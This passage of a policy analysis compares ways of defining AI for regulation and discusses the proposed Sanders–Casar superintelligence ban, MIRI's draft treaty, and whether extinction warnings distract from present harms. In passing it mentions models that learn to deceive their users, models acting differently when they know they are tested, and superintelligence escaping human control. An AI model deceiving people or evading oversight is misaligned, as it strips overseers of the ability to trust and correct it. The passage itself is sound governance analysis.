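Schuett concluded that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope, because it covers game-playing programs that need no regulation. He suggested starting from the risk and defining what causes it, which could be a technique, an application or a capability. Any one of these used alone will cover some harmless systems or miss some risky ones. For example, a law on systems that can move physical objects would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots, though only the robots are likely to injure somebody. He therefore recommended combining elements, as in a law on facial recognition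 systems that are used for law enforcement and built with supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added condition excludes some harmless systems, but it also gives developers another way to avoid the law. In this example, a police force could avoid the law by buying a system trained in a different way.

### Use

Rules based on how a system is used meet most of these criteria. An employer knows when it is hiring, and courts have applied employment law for decades without needing to understand software. Wang and colleagues prefer rules on use for the reasons given earlier, and would turn to technical properties such as training compute only as a last resort. They also want regulators to consider all the steps that lead to a harm, not just those involving AI, and to strengthen the obstacles along the way.

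One reason Wang and colleagues give is that companies can design their products to avoid a technical rule. They cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which they say covers plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, a way of joining genetic material in a laboratory. Seed producers turned instead to mutagenesis, in which they treated plants with chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes and kept the plants with useful traits. Wang and colleagues say the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. Breeders had used radiation for decades before the EU regulated genetic engineering, so the law probably did more to keep an old technique attractive than to prompt a new one. Even so, a rule on the safety of new crops, however breeders produced them, would have given producers no reason to switch.

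Rules on use can also cover too much. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied to AI that materially affected somebody's access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. They also caution against relying on rules on use alone, because if a model has learned during training to deceive people, its users may be the victims and have little chance of detecting the problem.

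Wang and colleagues would accept a technical trigger only if regulating uses and outcomes is demonstrably impractical, the rule's benefits outweigh its harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself. One candidate is a requirement that image generators block sexual images of real people who have not consented. Anyone can make such images cheaply and in large numbers, and they are hard to remove afterwards. However, people have found ways around the existing filters.

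The conditions are harder to apply to catastrophes. Wang and colleagues say the harm should be "evidence-based", but they also say there is little or no historical data on catastrophic harms. Regulators would never act in time if they required past cases, but they could justify almost any rule if any coherent scenario counted as evidence. The conditions are most useful if "evidence" includes test results and expert analysis of how an attack would work, as well as records of past harm.

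### Resilience and irreversible harm

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for much more effort on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience was already their main answer to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, issued security fixes faster, and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Defenders also rely on automated tools that find flaws far faster than any person could and have been free for years.

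For biological attacks, they recommend the DNA screening described earlier and tracking dangerous materials. Like screening, better computer security works whatever software the attacker uses, so it doesn't require a legal definition of AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep dangerous models out of circulation for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but AI has no such bottleneck. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. Governments that tried to restrict access might end up licensing models and limiting what researchers can publish. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

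The main reply is that some harms cannot be undone. Cybersecurity improved largely because companies survived attacks and learned from them. A pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone learned what to change, so Wang and colleagues accept that catastrophic risks may need rules in advance. Resilience may also take too long to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is poor at the funding and coordination it requires. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in capabilities. If that is right, many defences would not be ready.

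The two positions are partly compatible. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and even a three-month delay is valuable if hospitals and power companies use it to fix their systems. But a government that wants to test models before release still needs a trigger for deciding which ones to ask for.

### Training compute

Compute is attractive because developers must obtain chips before they can train a model, so regulators can check it early. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can track compute to see which companies are scaling up and to predict roughly what a new model will be able to do. Regulators don't have to guess how customers will use the model. A high threshold also exempts almost every small company.

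The weakness is that compute measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more out of the same amount. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put the improvement in algorithms at about 400% a year. Taken literally, this means that a developer can reach the same capability with a fifth of the compute after one year:

10²⁶ FLOP → 2 × 10²⁵ after one year → 4 × 10²⁴ after two years

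If a capability first required enough compute to reach California's threshold, the compute needed for it would drop below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, in about 17 months. Ball's figure is a rough estimate, but even if efficiency only doubled each year, the drop would take about 40 months. A fixed threshold also comes to cover models that are no longer exceptional, as the EU's already does, so it can become both under-inclusive and over-inclusive.

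The shift towards later training and longer computation when answering further weakens compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 trained to reason through a problem before answering. It outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047.

Even a precise threshold depends on what developers have to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if the rules leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training, developers could keep substantial parts of their work outside oversight. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a company uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a second model that stays below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide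 whether to count some of the first model's compute toward the second, and states might decide differently.

### Measured capability

Tests of capability are closer to the danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition moves with the technology, so nobody has to keep amending a number. But it covers few systems when progress is slow, because last year's best system is then almost as good as this year's, and many more when progress is fast, including some that are far behind the new leaders. A developer also can't be sure when it starts training a system whether the definition will cover it, because that depends partly on its competitors.

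A law could instead apply to models with a specific dangerous capability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would discourage companies from testing for it. A company that never checked whether its model could help with a cyberattack would have no result to report. They add that dangerous behaviour may first appear during training, when it is hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which test results should cause concern. They think regulation should, for now, mainly help find out how dangerous these systems are, which a law cannot do if it applies only once the danger is known.

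Legislators could solve part of this problem by requiring tests first and basing stricter duties on the results. They would then need another rule to decide who has to run the tests.

### The developer's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this with financial regulation, where regulators supervise the bank because it can make a safe product risky overnight by managing its money badly. Drug regulators approve each product instead, because a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

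Spending is easier to check than capability because companies keep accounts, and the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. A spending trigger also lets regulators address dangers from a company's conduct, such as poorly protecting its research secrets or failing to screen employees who might sabotage its safety systems. Regulators could require the company to report regularly on any dangerous new capability in any of its models. Nobody would have to decide whether a retrained model was legally a new one, which would help with the unexpected effects of fine-tuning.

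A company might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find the small-developer objection more worrying. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, a company that spends $5 million could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and the law would not cover it. They argue that the largest developers would still need special oversight because new dangers are likely to appear there first. For everyone else, they admit they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure and warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

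Their sample wording also still relies on the distinction between narrow and advanced AI. It counts only spending on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks", so a company could spend $2 billion on protein models and remain outside the law. A legislator could count all AI spending instead, but the law might then cover carmakers and banks that have never trained a frontier model. California and New York avoid that problem by applying their strictest duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, but this leaves out any developer below either threshold.

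### A threshold for each kind of danger

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of frontier AI could miss a system whose training data makes it dangerous in one field even though it does poorly on general tests. They suggest that a law could set several thresholds and cover any system that meets at least one. One threshold would be for general capability, and each of the others would be for a "risk vertical", such as biology. A regulator could then require safeguards for a dangerous protein model without deciding whether protein design is one task or several.

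Somebody would still have to choose the dangers and design a test for each. Wang and colleagues recommend considering the whole series of steps that leads to a harm, which offers a way to begin. Regulators would list the obstacles between an intention and a harm, work out which ones existing laws rely on, and ask whether AI removes them. Laws against biological weapons rely heavily on controlling hazardous materials and laboratories. A model that only explains published science leaves those controls in place, while one that could help somebody do without controlled materials would undermine them. A biology threshold should therefore measure the second ability, although testing for it safely would be difficult.

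Separate thresholds can adapt to new evidence, but they are less precise than a single number and take more work to apply. They also miss any danger that nobody has listed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that expert regulators could quickly exempt systems that cross a threshold but pose little risk. This would reduce the burden on low-risk projects if the regulator had enough experts.

### Three cases

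Suppose a software firm with 20 employees sells a tool that ranks job applicants. A university laboratory with a budget of $3 million trains a biological model with 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model turns out to be unusually good at predicting dangerous changes in viruses. A company that spends several billion dollars a year on AI trains a frontier chatbot with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table assumes thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP and $1 billion.

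| Trigger | Hiring tool | Laboratory's biological model | Frontier chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Covered | Probably missed, since its stated use is research | Covered only in regulated uses |
| Training compute | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Measured general capability | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Developer's spending | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Threshold for each danger | Covered only if discrimination is on the list | Covered if somebody tests it | Covered for each threshold it crosses |

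The law would cover the same systems here whether its trigger was compute, general capability or spending, because large budgets buy large training runs, which tend to produce capable models. Using all three would help with unusual cases, such as a cheap model that performs exceptionally well, but it would not cover the hiring tool or the laboratory. Rules on use suit the hiring tool best. If an employer built the tool on the frontier chatbot, a law could apply one trigger to the employer and another to the chatbot's developer without contradiction.

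The laboratory is the hardest case, because a biology threshold works only if somebody runs the test, and the laboratory's researchers may not suspect that they need to. A law could use the training data as a first trigger. Anyone who trained a model on detailed data about dangerous human viruses would have to run a standard test, and would have to restrict access only if the model scored too high. The trigger would be easy to apply, because the researchers would know what data they had used. Some might choose other data to avoid the test, as the seed producers chose another technique, but a model trained on less dangerous data would often be less dangerous too.

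The duties should also suit whoever has to meet them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly, while general principles adapt better but leave companies less certain about what to do. It recommends starting with principles for frontier developers, partly because those companies can cope with the uncertainty. A university laboratory usually can't, so it would need to know exactly which data trigger the duty, which test to run and what score is too high.

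## Could the law permit narrow AI and forbid the most advanced kind?

The triggers in the previous section determine which developers have to test a system, report on it or restrict access to it. Some proposals would go further and stop developers from building the most advanced systems, while leaving people free to use the rest. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an international agreement with the same aim in 2025. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. All three proposals are easier to defend if people can get most of the benefits of AI without the most advanced kind.

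### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. That combination makes people effective, and a system with all three could replace them wholesale. Aguirre calls systems that lack at least one of the three "Tool AI". They can still be very powerful, but he thinks people could keep control of them.

Tool AI is a wider category than narrow AI. A chatbot that can discuss any subject but acts only with a person's approval is general and capable but not autonomous, so it could count as a tool. The proposal would therefore allow more than single-task software.

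Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so an injured person would have to prove that the system caused the harm but not that the developer was careless. Safe harbours would spare developers of more limited and controllable systems this liability. Aguirre also wants governments to cap the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it, because a system that runs fast enough may act before anyone can intervene. The most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before development began.

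Driverless taxi software is highly autonomous, since it chooses the route, speed and manoeuvres, and it may drive better than most people. It would still qualify for a safe harbour because driving is all it can do. A cyclist hit by one of the taxis would sue under the ordinary law on cars and defective products, and the company running the taxis would still have to follow the usual safety and crash-reporting rules.

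Suppose the company then switches to a general-purpose model, so that a passenger can tell the taxi to collect a prescription, query the price and book a table for dinner. The taxi now has all three properties to some degree, and a court would have to decide whether it was general enough to lose the safe harbour. The company could avoid the question by using a separate system for the errands, one that cannot steer the taxi. Aguirre hopes that liability will push companies towards designs like this.

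The safe harbour doesn't depend on how much harm a system could do. A faulty update sent overnight to a million cars might kill more people than a general-purpose agent that handles a small firm's email. Ordinary vehicle regulation, which has the problems described earlier, would have to deal with the cars.

Autonomy is also easy to restore. A developer can sell a model that asks permission before it acts, and a customer can then write a few lines of code that approve every request. Unless the law makes the customer liable or requires the developer to make the change difficult, the safe harbour would still protect the system after the limit that qualified it had been removed.

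Engineers would need reliable ways to limit each property, and researchers are already working on some. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), came out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It is a research agenda and does not endorse a ban, but many of its priorities bear on the same three properties:

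- Autonomy: confining agents to controlled environments, giving them no more access than they need, and making sure people can interrupt them.
- Generality: filtering weapons-related material out of training data, or removing dangerous knowledge later in a way that further training cannot easily undo.
- Intelligence: mostly measurement, including tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and clear red lines for abilities that would let it undermine human control.

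A safe harbour for a model that had "unlearned" virology would do little for safety if a user could retrain it on the subject in an afternoon.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Senate bill went to the commerce committee and the House bill to the oversight committee, and neither has become law.

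News reports describe the ban differently partly because its sponsors changed the wording. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar applied the ban to any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies it to a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill text similarly.

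The change matters because leading models already matched experts on many standardised tests early in 2026, so a prosecutor could have argued that the first version covered products already on sale. The later wording sets a higher threshold but doesn't specify which people a system has to outperform. A system that outperformed a typical adult in 70 domains out of 100 but the best specialists in only 30 would be superintelligent on one reading and not on the other.

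Under the bill, a system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Such a system would be illegal even if it were bad at most things, whereas Aguirre's proposal exempts a system from the strictest rules if it lacks any one of the three properties.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Stan found the same number in the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, but developers who cross it only take on extra duties, while an American developer would have to stop. According to The Standard, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, or deploying one not yet released.

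The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Because the pause has no fixed end date, a president who disliked the department could prolong it by failing to staff the department. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

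Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Most narrow systems are trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. However, the reported threshold depends on compute alone, so the bill would pause a weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations but not a chatbot trained with 6 × 10²⁴. The ban on fine-tuning could also affect narrow uses of large models. Unless the law made exceptions, a hospital might be unable to adapt a 400-billion-parameter model to summarise patient records, and a developer might be unable to correct a security flaw.

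Casar also said the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. This difference matters because a literal ban on systems that can deceive people would cover a poker program that bluffs.

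People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business. With penalties this severe, developers need to know in advance what is illegal. They can check whether they will cross the compute threshold before training starts, but they may not be able to tell by then whether a system will meet the definition of superintelligence.

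The bill has little chance of passing at present. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed it but it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even with a Democratic majority, the bill would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

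A rival bill, the Frontier Act, avoids having to define superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require audits and assessments based on a company's revenue and resources, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could respond to evidence about a particular company, but would have to find the danger in time to stop it.

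### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI applications. The body that runs the agreement could authorise exceptions in fields it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The driverless-taxi company could therefore apply for permission to train a very large driving model.

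The limits are much stricter than those in the American bill. For new models the size of those in earlier sections, the results would be:

| New model | Training compute (FLOP) | US bill's pause | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model like the open ESM3 | 2.7 × 10²¹ | Outside | Outside |
| Language model, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | Outside | Monitored |
| Protein model like the largest ESM3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Outside | Forbidden without an exception |
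| Language model, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Outside | Forbidden |
| Language model, 400 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Paused | Forbidden |

Exceptions for narrow AI would be difficult to administer. The developer of the protein model, for example, could apply for a medical technology exception, but officials would still have to judge whether that particular model was dangerous, because a narrow model can be.

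### Are tools enough?

ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Aguirre also expects faster science and better medicine, but expects them to come from tools. They disagree about how much people would lose by giving up systems that combine all three properties.

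K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, described an alternative to such systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task. At a drug company, for example, one service might search the literature, a second propose molecules, a third predict which would be toxic and a fourth plan how to make them. People would set the goals and the budget. If the company needed a test for a rare side effect, other services would help engineers build one. Because the collection includes services that develop new services, it could eventually do as wide a range of work as an artificial general intelligence, without any single agent pursuing goals of its own.

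Drexler's account makes the premise more plausible, but it doesn't fit the proposed bans very well. In his account, new services would come largely from automated AI research, and Casar said in a statement that the bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Drexler's engineers could stay in charge, but the line between helping engineers and replacing them is not obvious. The services also have to be coordinated, and the general-purpose agents described earlier can already do some of that. A company that let those agents do all the coordination would have built the kind of system Aguirre wants to prevent.

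Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies would turn tool AIs into agents because agents outcompete tools. One reason is speed, since a tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice. If a job has 200 steps and the software needs three seconds for each, an agent would finish in ten minutes. If a person spent a minute approving every step, the job would take three and a half hours.

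His other reason is that agents can be better at thinking. A system that chooses which experiment to run, which data to learn from or which line of reasoning to continue can learn more from the same effort than one that only processes what people give it. If so, developers who removed a system's ability to act would also make it less intelligent, and the three properties would be harder to separate than Aguirre's proposal assumes.

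Events since 2016 support Branwen's prediction about what companies would build. The Singapore Consensus reports that the deployment of AI agents increased sharply in 2025 and that the agents became more autonomous. It also reports that doubts about their reliability and security have become a barrier to adoption, so autonomy has commercial disadvantages as well as advantages.

The time lost to human approval also depends on how often people have to give it. If only ten of the 200 steps were risky enough to need approval, the job would take 20 minutes instead of three and a half hours. Selective approval would preserve much of the agent's advantage. But the software or its developer would have to identify the risky steps correctly, and a busy reviewer might approve them without looking.

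More importantly, Branwen's argument explains why a company that kept people in charge would lose customers to one that didn't, but not why society would be worse off if the law slowed both companies equally. How much society would lose depends on the field. In medicine, laboratory work and clinical trials take years, so a tool that proposed good drugs might deliver most of what a fully autonomous system could. In software or mathematics, where a computer can often check the results, people may be the slowest part of the process, and the loss could be large. The premise therefore seems reasonable for many of the benefits people care about most, but not for all of them.

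### Could anyone verify a ban?

Aguirre thinks a compute cap is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Governments could track the chips and require them to have security features, like those in modern phones, that enforce the cap. This contradicts the view of Kapoor and Narayanan, described earlier, that AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Both sides have a point, because chips are a bottleneck for training a frontier model but not for copying an existing one. The Singapore Consensus estimates that models anyone can download are three to twelve months behind the frontier, so a ban could stop further progress but could not withdraw models that developers had already published.

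Inspectors would have to watch quite small collections of chips. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen H100s, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The limit would prevent a small hidden cluster from training a forbidden model quickly, but would bring many university departments and ordinary companies under inspection.

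Better algorithms would make the job harder every year. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department's secretary adjust the threshold annually. To keep up with the rate of improvement Ball estimated, the secretary would have to lower it to 4 × 10²³ within two years. That is below the compute of today's 8-billion-parameter model, so the pause or the charter requirement would apply to many more developers. MIRI proposes banning research that advances towards superintelligence, including research on more efficient training. This would keep the limits effective for longer, but inspectors would have to monitor what scientists work on as well as what their computers do, and ideas are easier to hide than data centres.

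### Would other countries overtake?

If the United States paused alone, developers elsewhere could continue, which is why MIRI's draft starts with a coalition of countries. Casar has acknowledged, according to Roll Call, that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would instruct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls, but the American pause would begin whether or not other countries had agreed.

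Aguirre replies that governments are racing to build superintelligence because they mistakenly think it would give them power. He expects such a system to take power from whoever built it. If he is right, a country gains nothing by building it first and has good reason to stop even if its rivals don't. But a government that disagrees has a strong reason to continue, and Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The argument can persuade only leaders who already think losing control is likely.

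Even leaders who accept the danger might not trust each other to stop. Monitoring could partly address this, because training a frontier model requires a great many chips, in one place or linked together, which foreign intelligence agencies have some chance of detecting. An agreement might therefore hold while training requires that many chips, and become harder to maintain as better algorithms reduce the number needed.

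### Dangerous tools

A ban on the most advanced general systems would still permit some dangerous narrow ones. Aguirre accepts that Tool AI would need careful management, and argues that societies can govern its risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies. This is a fair answer for driverless cars, because engineers can study crashes and correct faults. It is less convincing for irreversible harm, such as a pandemic started with a biological model's help.

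The American bill deals with this danger more directly if its ban on helping to design weapons applies below the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It could then cover a small protein model, however narrow, but the department would face the difficulties described earlier in finding and testing such models. If the ban applies only above the threshold, it would miss both the open and the largest versions of ESM3.

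## Does concern about advanced AI draw attention from narrow systems?

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence are asking Congress to spend time on a system that nobody has built, while employers and welfare offices already use software with faults that researchers have documented. Some critics say that concern about advanced AI takes attention and money away from harms that are already happening. Experiments on public opinion have found little sign of this, but they can't show what happens inside a legislature or a charitable foundation. In 2026, rules on narrow systems lost ground while laws on frontier models advanced. This seems to support the critics, but most of the pattern has simpler explanations.

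### The distraction argument

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argues that people who rank hypothetical dangers above existing harms shift money and legislators' attention away from those harms. Her *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023) gives examples such as software that wrongly identifies people as criminal suspects and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians, both of which are narrow systems. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes a similar case and adds the example of routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice.

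The claim is most plausible for institutions with a fixed budget. An engineer who spends a year designing tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons can't spend the same year on tests for hiring software. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI safety begins with addressing algorithmic harms now* (2024) describes a letter from civil-society groups about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had just taken on much of the US government's AI safety work. The groups asked that NIST's work on speculative harms not overshadow well-known ones.

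Another version of the argument is about who is heard. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* responds to the alarm that followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. It argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists treat the people who build the technology as the experts on its dangers. If legislators do the same, they may hear a lot about losing control of future models and very little from people who audit welfare software.

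*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument formally to test it. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus on future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

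Swoboda and colleagues reject most of this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains the growth better than fear of extinction does. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his reasons was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

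These are good objections to the claim that distraction is inevitable, but they don't rule out some distraction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the two concerns can compete. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning the training data, which might do little to prevent a loss of control. Their examples are mostly from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, President Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so the group has some interest in the answer.

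### "Near-term" and "long-term"

People often describe this dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the divide a mistake. They argue that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and research, which could strongly affect what happens later, and that people working on current problems could benefit from the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term.

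Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, go further and argue that the two labels merge four separate differences. Researchers may disagree about which AI capabilities to study, how far ahead to look for effects, how much certainty to require, and whether to give priority to the most extreme harms. All four are matters of degree. Cases from earlier sections show how differently they can combine:

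| Concern | AI capabilities | Timing of the harm | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased welfare-fraud model | Current | Immediate, though debts can last for years | Well documented | Thousands of families |
| Protein model that helps with a weapon | Current or somewhat better | Unknown | Speculative | Possibly millions of people |
| Many AI systems gradually weakening society | Mostly current | Decades | Speculative | Possibly a whole civilisation |
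| Superintelligence escaping control | Far beyond current | Unknown | Speculative and disputed | Possibly everyone |

Only the first and last rows fit the usual labels. An agency that moved all its staff from "near-term" to "long-term" problems might miss the protein model, because it already exists, and might also ignore the slow damage from ordinary systems.

The labels can also make people argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was not a threat, citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, had never claimed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet.

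Projects still compete for resources even when the four differences are separated. A foundation with $10 million has to choose between them, but it can then ask whether a project would help with more than one concern. *Bridging the gap* suggests that the two communities could make an "incompletely theorised agreement", a legal term for an agreement between people who support the same action for different reasons. For example, someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about bioweapons might both support independent testing and incident reports, though they would probably disagree about what to test first.

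### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

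In each experiment, the researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

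Participants then rated statements about AI on up to three measures: whether AI was capable of causing a particular outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, people who read about extinction should give lower ratings to immediate risks than the control group. The results were:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
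|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four results would fall below 0.05 by chance if no hypothesis were true. They therefore adjusted the P-values upwards.

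Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Reading about extinction therefore seems to make people somewhat more worried about it without making them less worried about anything else.

The only sign of distraction in the table is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, and was also the better test because participants rated every statement, while those in the second rated one of each type chosen at random. Still, the paper's title overstates its results, which the researchers describe as no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes is also more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current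 AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically draw attention from present ones.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, which is odd if they took "existential" literally. Perhaps they found extinction too improbable to think about seriously.

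### Why public concern is not enough

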